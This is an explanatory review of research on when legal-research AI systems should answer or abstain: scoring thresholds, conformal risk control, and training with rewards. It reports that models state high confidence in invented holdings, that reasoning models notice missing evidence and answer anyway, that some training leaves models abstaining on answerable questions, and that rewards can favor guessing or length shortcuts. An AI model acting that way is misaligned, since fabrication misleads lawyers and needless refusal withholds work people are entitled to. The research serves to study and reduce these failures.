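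*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 scores a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The penalty *L* is therefore 1, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Under this scoring, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is far too low a standard for a court filing. Ordinary accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and guessing is always worthwhile.

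This scoring rule is Chow's rule with a different zero point. Chow's payoffs are 0 for a right answer, −1 for an abstention and −*k* for an error, and adding 1 to each gives 1, 0 and −(*k* − 1). A 4-point penalty for errors therefore gives the same 0.8 threshold as Chow's rule when an error is penalized five times as heavily as an abstention.

The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. On the SimpleQA factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong and mostly abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. But if a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with a net score of about −5 per 100 questions compared with −56 for o4-mini.

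Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the average score per question from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4, with smaller gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher. Stating a threshold in the prompt is worth doing, but a builder who needs a strict one should enforce it in software.

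### Commit or Abstain?

Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested how models choose between answering and abstaining when a legal holding is missing. The questions come from CaseHOLD, a dataset of excerpts from American court opinions. Each excerpt cites a case and originally stated its holding in parentheses. The dataset blanks out the holding and offers five candidates, the real one and four similarly worded holdings from other citations.

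Demir used all 5,314 CaseHOLD test items and added a sixth option to each, saying that none of the listed holdings was correct. In 1,670 randomly chosen items, Demir replaced the real holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct. The replacements were about as similar to the real holding as the original wrong options were, so they didn't stand out.

Six of the ten models were generative, meaning they write text. The other four were decision models, which are built on language models but return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The company TypeSafe introduced this type in September 2026 with a model called Jev.

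| Model | Type | Chose a holding when the right one was missing | Abstained when the right one was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% |
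| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% |

The generative models chose a holding in 38 to 86 percent of the items where none was correct. Jev did so least often, in 30 percent, but it abstained on more than a quarter of the items it could have answered.

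All six models were small or inexpensive, so these figures don't measure what the strongest generative models can do. Demir ran five of them at the lowest reasoning setting above none, and GPT-4o-mini has no reasoning setting. All six had to reply with only the letter of an option. More reasoning might help, although some earlier research found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining.

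Jev's low rate of wrong choices comes more from abstaining readily than from detecting when the right holding is missing. Its probability for "none of these" ranked a random item without the right holding above a random item with it 78.4 percent of the time, against 88.7 percent for pplx-decider. Pplx-decider just needed a better threshold. By default it chose the most likely option, but when Demir lowered the probability of "none" at which it abstained, its false abstentions rose from 1.8 to 4.2 percent and its wrong choices fell from 56.5 to 42.3 percent. On this test set, that is about 237 fewer wrong choices and about 87 more false abstentions, which is an improvement even if the two mistakes are equally bad. Gemini still did slightly better at that rate of false abstention, with 37.8 percent wrong choices.

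Asking a generative model for its confidence also provides an adjustable threshold, but the stated confidence can be badly off. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave an average confidence of 91 percent to its choices on items with no correct holding. A user who treated this number as a probability and applied Chow's rule with *k* = 5 would release many of these wrong choices. Withholding answers below 90 percent confidence did reduce wrong choices to about the level of a system with a decision model as a check, but only someone with labeled examples could have known that 90 percent was a good cutoff.

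### Combining two models

Demir also used decision models to check the generative models' answers. The veto policy releases the generative model's answer unless the decision model's probability for "none" is above a threshold. The agreement policy releases an answer only if both models choose the same option, and it sends everything else to a person. A third policy, meant mainly to save money, runs the decision model first and calls the generative model only when the decision model has low confidence. Demir tuned the thresholds on 30 percent of the items and measured the results on the rest.

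On its own, Gemini gave a wrong holding for 18.4 percent of all items, including some for which the right holding was present. Requiring agreement with pplx-decider cut this to 9.4 percent, because the two models often fail on different items, and added only about 1 percent to the cost. It also raised the share of items sent to a lawyer even though the right holding was present, from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The lawyer does slightly more than one extra review for each wrong holding avoided, which is a very good trade.

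Demir counts an abstention as correct when the holding is missing, so the share of items with a correct result fell only slightly, from 78.5 to 78.0 percent. The policy sent some right answers to review but caught almost as many missing holdings.

The best policy depends on *k*, which is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. When the two were equally bad, a decision model alone did nearly as well as any combination. At *k* = 5, a combination was best for every pair of models. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half the items to a person and reduced wrong citations to about 2 percent or less. At that point, the system is mainly useful for sorting what a lawyer has to read.

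A replaced holding is also only one kind of missing source. The model always had the passage and the candidates, and the opinions were public. Demir found that Gemini picked the right holding 74.4 percent of the time from the case's citation alone, so it remembered many of these cases. Removing the names and citations lowered accuracy only slightly on the original questions, which suggests that the models didn't depend on memory there. A model judging an unreported order would have no such memory to use.

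### Comparing the cost of two systems

A firm might compare two invented systems, similar to Gemini and Jev, on 1,000 questions, 200 of which have missing sources. System A answers 40 percent of the questions with missing sources and wrongly abstains on 5 percent of the others. For System B, these rates are 30 and 26 percent, respectively. For simplicity, we assume that every answer to a question with a missing source is wrong and that the systems make no other errors.

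| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap errors | 80 | 60 |
| False abstentions | 40 | 208 |
| Answers released | 840 | 652 |
| Selective risk | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Total cost | 80*k* + 40 | 60*k* + 208 |

System B makes 20 fewer errors but 168 more false abstentions, so its total penalty is lower only when *k* is above 168/20, or 8.4. This calculation assumes no penalty for abstaining when the source is missing. If the firm assigned a penalty of 1 to every abstention, as in Chow's rule, the break-even point would be 9.4.

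Selective risk alone would not show the tradeoff between the two systems, because it is almost the same for both. B makes a quarter fewer errors but also answers far fewer questions, so errors make up nearly as large a share of its answers as they do of A's.

The break-even point also depends heavily on how many sources are missing. Let *q* be the share of questions with missing sources, *e* a system's gap error rate and *a* its false abstention rate. System B is cheaper when

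*k* > (1 − *q*)(*a*_B − *a*_A) / [*q*(*e*_A − *e*_B)].

If 5 percent of the sources were missing, *k* would have to be above about 40 for B to be the better choice. If half were missing, a *k* of 2.1 would be enough. If 80 percent were missing, as may happen in a closed domain, B would be better even if an error were no worse than a false abstention. A threshold that suits published appeals can therefore be much too loose for unreported orders.

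Demir knows of no empirical estimate of *k* for legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm should choose it, not the vendor. One way to start is to ask lawyers how many unnecessary lookups they would accept to avoid one unsupported answer. Their replies should vary with the task. An error may waste only a few minutes if the lawyer will read every case before citing it, but it can lead to a sanction if it reaches a judge.

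### When wrong answers look certain

A threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones only if their scores differ. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied scores based on entropy, which measures how spread out a model's possible answers are. One such score, semantic entropy, is near zero when the model's sampled answers agree. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered trivia questions, a large group of answers, including both right and wrong ones, had almost no entropy.

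Suppose 100 answers have zero entropy and 20 of them are wrong. Any threshold accepts or rejects all 100 together, so the system can't get its error rate below 20 percent except by never answering. Phillips and colleagues found a similar limit for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on biomedical questions, where entropy scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15 percent while the model still answered a useful share of them. When they set thresholds for stricter targets, the actual error rates were well above those targets.

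Adding a probe of the model's activations lowered the floor. Across four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions, a score combining the probe with entropy was usually better than entropy alone. The main exception was semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions.

When a source is missing, a sufficiency score for the retrieved passages may be a better addition than the probe because it draws on different evidence. The probe on the largest OLMo 2 model did little better than chance on unseen facts.

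### Conformal risk control

A firm might test its assistant on labeled questions and pick the loosest threshold at which no more than 10 percent of the released answers are wrong. The error rate in use could easily exceed 10 percent, because the labeled questions are only a sample and the firm chose the threshold that just passed on them. Conformal risk control adds a safety margin to account for this.

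In its basic form, the method controls a loss that can only fall or stay the same as the threshold becomes stricter. An example is a loss of 1 when the system releases a wrong answer and 0 when it doesn't. With *n* labeled questions and a target of *α*, the builder chooses the loosest threshold for which

(released wrong answers + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 999 labeled questions and a target of 5 percent, the threshold can allow at most 49 wrong answers. The chance that the system releases a wrong answer to the next question is then at most 5 percent, on average over possible sets of labeled questions. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next question as a wrong answer.

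The guarantee depends on the labeled questions and the next question being exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Questions drawn at random from the same stream are exchangeable. The guarantee holds however good or bad the score is, but a poor score will make the system abstain more.

This basic guarantee is too weak for most lawyers because it counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. A system that answered only 100 of the 999 questions and got 49 of them wrong would pass. Lawyers care more about selective risk, which can rise when the threshold becomes stricter, as in the ten-question example. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, explain that the usual guarantee therefore doesn't apply to selective risk. Their method controls selective risk only in the limit, as the number of labeled questions grows. With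 a target of 15 percent, its average error rate was 14.3 percent on conversational questions, where it released 46.2 percent of the answers, and 13.8 percent on medical questions, where it released 58.7 percent.

Another approach calculates an upper bound on the selective risk at each threshold. The builder chooses a small probability *δ*, often 5 percent, that the true risk may exceed the bound. If all *n* released answers in the labeled set were right, the bound is

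1 − *δ*^(1/*n*).

If *δ* is 5 percent, the system must release at least 29 answers without an error to show that the risk is at most 10 percent, and at least 299 to show that it is at most 1 percent. If it released 100 answers, a target of 10 percent would allow at most four errors, because a fifth would push the bound just above 10 percent.

Even this method can exceed the target error rate more often than *δ* allows. Salem and colleagues used it on school science questions, with a target of 10 percent and *δ* at 5 percent. In repeated random splits of the same questions, the error rate exceeded the target in 9 to 11 percent of trials, depending on the model. They attribute this to the small labeled sets. Another likely reason is that the procedure tried 100 thresholds and kept the loosest one that passed, which made it more likely that one would pass by chance. Starting with the strictest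 threshold and stopping at the first failure avoids this problem.

### New kinds of gap

A threshold can fail when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. In the earlier comparison, System A had a selective risk of 9.5 percent when 20 percent of the sources were missing. If that share doubled to 40 percent and both of A's error rates stayed the same, A would release 730 answers and get 160 of them wrong, a selective risk of 22 percent.

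Salem and colleagues produced a similar failure by changing the mix of easy and hard questions. They set one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10 percent target in 47 percent of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. They had defined difficulty using the same score as the threshold, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, the error rate still exceeded the target in 31 to 39 percent of trials across three models.

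Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty worked much better. With the original definition of difficulty, neither Qwen nor Llama exceeded the target in any trial. With the other model's score, they exceeded it in 2 percent of trials. Gemma 3 4B still exceeded it in 7 to 11 percent, because its scores did a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones.

Their full method arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions at the top to narrow groups at the bottom. It divides *δ* by the number of groups so the guarantee covers all of them. The system tries the narrowest group's threshold first. If that group has too few labeled examples or its threshold rejects the question, the system tries the broader group above it. This kept the error rate below the target in all 500 trials for Qwen and Llama, but the answer rate fell from 84.9 to 47.8 percent for Qwen and from 69.5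 to 47.5 percent for Llama.

For a legal assistant, the rows of the coverage record are natural groups, so published appeals, unpublished appeals and trial orders can each have their own threshold. But separate thresholds don't protect against a kind of gap nobody has seen before. Suppose the firm calibrates its assistant when the usual problem is missing orders, and then a faulty update leaves last year's agency rules in the index. The old rules look like complete answers, so the sufficiency scores are high. Because the labeled questions included nothing like this, the error rate on such questions could be as high as 100 percent. A broader group's threshold doesn't help either, because its guarantee holds only for the mix of questions used to set it.

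A new prompt can also invalidate a threshold. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its error rate rose from 7.3 to 20.3 percent. Setting a new threshold reduced it to 6.7 percent, but the model answered only 36 percent of the questions. A firm should therefore repeat the calibration whenever it changes the prompt, model, search engine or collection. For a new type of document, it should have the assistant abstain or send its answers to a person until there are enough labeled questions. In one test on a new dataset, 25 labeled questions were too few to allow any answers, while 500 allowed Llama to answer 70 percent of the questions.

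### Targets that no threshold can meet cheaply

Some targets require many abstentions however good the score is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple lower limit. Let *μ* be the error rate if the system answers everything, and let *A* be the share of questions on which it abstains. In the best case, every abstention removes an error, so the remaining errors are *μ* − *A* and the remaining answers are 1 − *A*. Keeping the selective risk at or below *α* requires

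(*μ* − *A*) / (1 − *A*) ≤ *α*, or *A* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*).

If 80 percent of a firm's questions have missing sources and the assistant would get all of those wrong, keeping errors to 5 percent of answered questions means abstaining on at least 79 percent of all questions. Adding documents can reduce this minimum because it lowers *μ*, but a better threshold can't. The firm should make this calculation before it spends time on calibration.

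Kotte tested six open models on eight datasets with several scores and targets, for a total of 716 combinations. Depending on the statistical bound, the method could certify only 7 to 11 percent of them. Most failures came from tasks on which the models made too many errors to begin with. Kotte then applied thresholds set on one dataset to another, where the models' error rates were 40 to 84 percent and the target was 10 percent. The selective risk exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

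Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't help in those cases, although it worked well when the questions changed gradually. A stricter monitor met the target in all 16 by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the risk. Unlike most deployed systems, however, the monitor was given the right answer to every question, including those on which it had abstained.

Kotte proved that if a system learns the results only for answers it releases, and the questions can change in any way, no procedure can guarantee the target and still answer any questions. A firm that checks only released answers also can't tell how many of its abstentions were unnecessary. It should therefore check a random sample of abstentions too, even though in a closed domain that may mean paying the court clerk for orders the assistant couldn't find.

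## Training a model to abstain when evidence is missing

A threshold can only release or withhold an answer the model has already written. If invented answers get high scores, a threshold that blocks them also blocks many good answers. Training can change the model so that it abstains when the passages lack the answer. The builder first chooses the training examples, then the objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers), and then the checks for whether the model learned to abstain in the right cases.

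Builders often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Each example usually contains a question, passages that contain the answer, and the answer. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, point out that such examples don't show the model what to do when the evidence is missing. One model could abstain and another could guess, and both would fit the training data equally well. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B only on answerable questions, it got 66.1 percent of the answerable test questions right, but it also answered every question whose evidence was missing.

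Fine-tuning a model on a firm's own files has the same problem, because the files contain no examples of what the firm lacks. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) compared an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on information about a user, with a system that searched for that information. When the answer was absent, the adapter abstained 8.7 percent of the time and the search system 99 percent. Part of the difference came from the prompt, because only the search system was instructed to say no if the passages were irrelevant. With the same instruction, the adapter abstained 53.3 percent of the time. Its training had included no examples of things the user had never discussed.

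### Simulating a missing source

To simulate a missing source, the builder takes a question with a known supporting passage, removes that passage, and changes the target response from the answer to an abstention. The choice of remaining passages is very important. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns against giving half the questions only their supporting passages and the other half randomly chosen ones, because the passages' topic alone would then reveal whether the model should abstain.

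Their own method runs several search engines on each question and always keeps the same number of passages. Half the examples include the supporting passage, which replaces the lowest-ranked result if the search missed it. In the other half, distractors (passages that lack the answer) replace any supporting passages. The other passages keep their order, so the model can't infer the label from the number or order of passages.

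Li and colleagues use three versions of each question. One has the supporting documents *S*, another has *S* together with distractors *D*, and the third has only *D*. Training minimizes

loss = −log *p*(answer | *S*) − log *p*(answer | *S*, *D*) − ½ log *p*(abstention | *D*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the target response. Without the last term, the loss places no constraint on what the model does when the support is missing. The middle term prevents the model from treating distractors as a reason to abstain when the support is also there.

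They then changed the training examples to see which parts mattered. These are the average results on four public datasets.

| Training examples | Right answers when evidence is present | Questions answered when evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain | 30.1% | 33.2% |
| Answers only | 66.1% | 100% |
| Answers, plus abstentions on unrelated passages | 65.6% | 66.6% |
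| Abstentions only | 0% | 0% |
| Answers, plus abstentions on matched passages | 66.1% | 0% |

A model that learns to abstain on unrelated passages still answers most questions when the passages are on topic. A model trained without answerable examples learns to abstain on everything. The perfect result in the last row is probably due in part to the test, which simulates missing evidence the same way the training set does. A firm shouldn't expect zero errors when evidence is actually missing, but the comparison is strong evidence for using matched examples.

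### A worked case from Victorian criminal law

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to law. They trained reward models, which score responses and are used to train another model to produce higher-scoring ones. They started with 100 expert-written questions and 4,876 passages from the Criminal Charge Book, a guide for judges in the Australian state of Victoria. The experts deliberately worded the questions differently from the passages that answer them.

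Removing only the supporting passage could leave the same rule in a neighboring section, so the researchers removed the passage's whole topic family, meaning every passage whose section number starts with the same two parts. Sections 5.7.3 and 5.7.11, for example, both belong to family 5.7. The unanswerable context contained ten distractors, while the matching answerable context contained the supporting passage and nine distractors from other families. The researchers chose distractors in three ways (at random, by keyword search and by vector search), which made six variants of each question.

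Four open models, with 14 to 744 billion parameters, answered each question in each variant, producing 2,400 responses. The models' own mistakes served as the bad answers, so nobody had to invent any. When the source was missing, the models correctly abstained in 95 percent of cases with random distractors, but in only about 74 percent with distractors from keyword or vector search. Random distractors are therefore easy examples that produce few mistakes to learn from.

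Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labeled the responses, and a fixed rule decided which of two responses was better. If the supporting passage was present, the rule applied these tests in order and stopped at the first difference:

1. An attempted answer beats an abstention.
2. An answer that the passages support better beats one that they support less well.
3. A correct conclusion beats an incorrect one.
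4. An answer with the necessary conditions and exceptions beats one that omits them.

If the supporting passage was missing, only one test applied, and an abstention beat any attempted answer, even a correct one.

The researchers compared the four responses in each of the 600 contexts, which gave 3,600 pairs, and dropped ties, which left 1,220. In 610 of these, an attempted answer beat an unnecessary abstention, and in 347 an abstention beat an unsupported answer. The remaining 263 compared two attempted answers. Half of the pairs therefore trained the models to answer when they could, which helps guard against excessive abstention.

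Three other language models repeated the labeling. Their labels kept the same winner in 91.7 percent of the pairs and reversed it in 1.2 percent. The rest became ties or otherwise dropped out. No lawyers checked the labels, so the models may share some mistakes.

### Preference optimization and length bias

The researchers trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred response *r*⁺ and a rejected response *r*⁻, the loss is

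−log *σ*(*β*[log(*π*(*r*⁺)/*π*₀(*r*⁺)) − log(*π*(*r*⁻)/*π*₀(*r*⁻))]).

Here *π* is the probability the model in training gives a response, *π*₀ is the starting model's probability, *σ* is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning only makes the preferred response more likely. On the same data, it raised the share of legal test pairs that Ministral-8B ranked correctly from 56.4 to 58.3 percent, while DPO raised it to 91.7 percent. This comparison favors DPO because the test measures the same difference that DPO increases.

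The first version of the legal data had a serious length bias. A response's total score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. When the source was missing, the preferred abstentions averaged about 12 tokens and the rejected answers about 104. If every token had a probability of 60 percent, the abstention would score about −6 and the answer about −53. A model could rank the abstention first because it is shorter, without reading the passages, and would do the same when the source was present.

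To correct this, Franzone and colleagues had a model rewrite the short responses. When the source was missing, the one-line abstention became two or three sentences about why the context was insufficient and which other sources would help. When the source was present, a confident answer from general knowledge replaced the rejected abstention. They also scored the legal test by the average per token instead of the total. The results for Ministral-8B were:

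| Training pairs | Legal test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General | 67.6% |
| Original legal | 61.9% |
| General and original legal | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal | 81.8% |
| General and length-balanced legal | 84.9% |

The best combination gained 25.6 points, but this probably overstates how much better the model became at judging evidence. The researchers rewrote the test pairs with the same prompts and the same model as the training pairs, so the trained model may partly have learned to recognize the style. The rewriting also removed the rejected abstentions from the answerable legal pairs, so those pairs no longer trained the model to avoid unnecessary abstention.

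A separate general test is more convincing. After training on the general and length-balanced legal pairs, Ministral-8B correctly ranked 78 percent of pairs where abstaining was right, up from 30 percent, and 93.0 percent of pairs where answering was right, up from 74.4 percent. A general preference for abstaining can't explain both improvements.

Franzone and colleagues also tested the reward models on American law. Ministral-8B improved from 54.2 to 70.4 percent on questions about state housing statutes, mainly because it no longer answered "yes" almost every time. On bar exam questions its score rose from 56.4 to 60.7 percent, which is within the margin of error for 117 questions. Two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test.

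This transfer is encouraging, but it concerns reading a legal source, not noticing that one is missing. Both American tests gave the model the relevant passage and measured whether it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The researchers describe the training data as mainly Victorian, but 1,600 of the 2,540 training pairs were general, so it is unclear how much the Victorian law contributed. They tested only how the models rank responses, not what the models write.

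### Training on "I don't know"

An older approach, *R-Tuning* (2023), finds the questions a model answers incorrectly, then fine-tunes it to say "I don't know" to those and give the correct answer to the others. The trained models were more accurate on the questions they did answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends the idea to retrieval, training the model to refuse when it and the retrieved passages together lack the needed knowledge.

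A model trained this way may learn to write "I don't know" far too often. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.1 8B using factual questions. They sampled 256 responses to each question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the trained model abstained 91.3 percent of the time, and its share of right answers fell from 83.0 to 2.4 percent.

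### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning doesn't require a fixed target for each question. The model writes several responses, a judge gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. In the version that Wei and colleagues used, the advantage of response *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A common binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. *TruthRL* instead gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

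Suppose a lawyer asks for the docket number of an order that the system can't find. The model writes two responses, one that abstains and one that invents a number.

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Invents a number | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the binary reward, both responses score exactly the group's average, so training doesn't favor the abstention. If another response in the group were correct, both would fall below the average by the same amount. Training can therefore never reinforce an abstention under this reward. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, so training reinforces the abstention and discourages the invented answer.

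The three-way reward also discourages abstaining when the model can usually answer. If two responses are right, one abstains and one is wrong, the average reward is 0.25 and the abstention has an advantage of about −0.3. Abstaining has a positive advantage only when the group has more wrong answers than right ones, so this scoring favors abstaining only when fewer than 50 percent of the attempted answers are right.

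Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it with retrieved passages on CRAG and three other datasets. The average results were:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
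| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Switching from the binary reward to the three-way reward prevented almost four wrong answers for every right answer lost. On difficult CRAG questions, which almost none of the methods got right, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained 84.5 percent of the time, while the model trained with the binary reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

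A reward of zero for abstaining won't suit every model. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions with different rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B, abstained | Granite 2B, right | Qwen3-4B, abstained | Qwen3-4B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% |
| −0.25 | 7.0% | 46.4% | 6.5% | 60.0% |
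| 0 | 78.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | 55.7% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |

The test sets had only about 100 questions, but the difference between the models is much too large to be due to chance. A builder should try several values on the model they plan to use.

Reinforcement learning can also fail because the model almost never abstains during training. On open-ended math problems, Granite abstained 0.03 percent of the time before training. At that rate, about one group of eight responses in 400 would contain an abstention to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained.

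Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30 percent of the answers. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 39 percent of the math problems. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the share of wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points, but the share of right answers fell by 31. A likely reason for this poor result is that random replacement teaches the model to abstain whether or not it can answer. The model could instead learn to abstain from examples with the supporting passage removed, which would not teach it to do this.

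### Reasoning models that notice the gap and answer anyway

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percent, even though writing out intermediate steps before answering should give a model more chances to notice missing information. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, using 20 datasets of questions with missing details, false premises, unknown answers and similar problems. The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer usually improved their accuracy but not their abstention, which sometimes got worse.

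Newer work found the same pattern in more recent models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with about 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They also abstained less accurately than the people in a small comparison study. On questions with missing information, the models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, and most of the rest was unnecessary.

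Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models notice missing information but fail to abstain in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*. A judge model checked separately whether the reasoning identified the missing information and whether the final answer abstained. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model noticed the problem in 45.3 percent of cases but abstained in only 18.6 percent, so it answered about three-fifths of the questions where it had noticed the problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) had reported a similar failure, in which reasoning models internally represented that a problem was unsolvable but didn't abstain. These findings suggest that better detection alone won't be enough to make models abstain.

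Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, requires the model to decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop and abstain. They first fine-tuned the models on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning. The reward has these parts:

- The model gets 1 point for following the format.
- It gets 1 point if the final response matches its verdict.
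- It gets 1 point for a right answer, or for abstaining when information is missing, and loses 1 point for abstaining on an answerable question.
- After a failure, a small adjustment of at most 0.1 favors shorter reasoning if information was missing and longer reasoning if it wasn't.

| Model and method | Noticed missing information | Abstained when information was missing | Right on answerable questions |
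|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, no extra training | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek 14B, instruction | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek 14B, plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 30B, no extra training | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3 30B, instruction | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
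| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

The method almost eliminated the gap between noticing that information is missing and abstaining, partly because the format makes the model stop once it judges a question "unanswerable". Qwen still failed to notice missing information in 27 percent of cases, no better than with an instruction alone. The trained models also abstained on 7.6 and 5.3 percent of the answerable questions.

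Tsvilodub and colleagues reward the model for stopping soon after it identifies what is missing. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and first mentions the missing information in sentence *k*, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

Suppose a model writes in its fifth sentence that a question omits the date of an order, then abstains. Its reward is about 0.63 if it writes 20 sentences and about 0.92 if it stops after six. A model could also increase its reward by mentioning the problem later, but the researchers found that the models mostly shortened their reasoning instead. Abstention improved by an average of 14.7 percent, the reasoning became 44 percent shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. A simple length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points.

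Rewarding only correct responses also improved abstention, as long as the training data included unanswerable questions on which abstaining counted as correct. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably make a model worse at abstaining, and the decline that Kirichenko and colleagues found probably came more from what the training rewarded than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Does the reward teach memory or evidence?

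The main objection to rewards like *TruthRL*'s is that they depend on whether an answer is right, not on whether the passages support it. Suppose a builder removes a court order from the passages, but the model learned the outcome in its original training. If it answers correctly, it receives a reward of +1 and becomes more likely to answer without the order next time. It learns to estimate its chance of being right, which may have little to do with the evidence in the passages.

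A model can also earn this reward by guessing. Suppose Judge Reyes grants 70 percent of motions to compel arbitration, and the training data includes questions about individual rulings with the orders removed. A model that always answers "granted" earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, while one that abstains earns nothing, so training would favor guessing without a source. A penalty of more than 2.33 points for a wrong answer would make abstaining better here, but if the judge granted 90 percent of motions, the penalty would have to exceed 9 points.

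But outcome rewards don't always favor memory. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied conflicts between what a model had learned and the evidence it received. In a controlled setting where both were known, reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the evidence when the evidence should win. The method strengthens whatever led to right answers during training. Memory and guessing will seldom succeed if the questions ask about invented documents and details nobody could guess, such as docket numbers. Using invented documents helps less with yes-or-no questions, where half the guesses may be right.

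A more direct solution ties the reward to the evidence in the prompt. In *GRACE*, the model has to state whether the passages are enough to answer the question. If they are, it copies the supporting sentences and answers. If they aren't, it may still answer from memory, with a warning.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Correct format, wrong judgment of the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly says that the evidence is insufficient | 1.5 |
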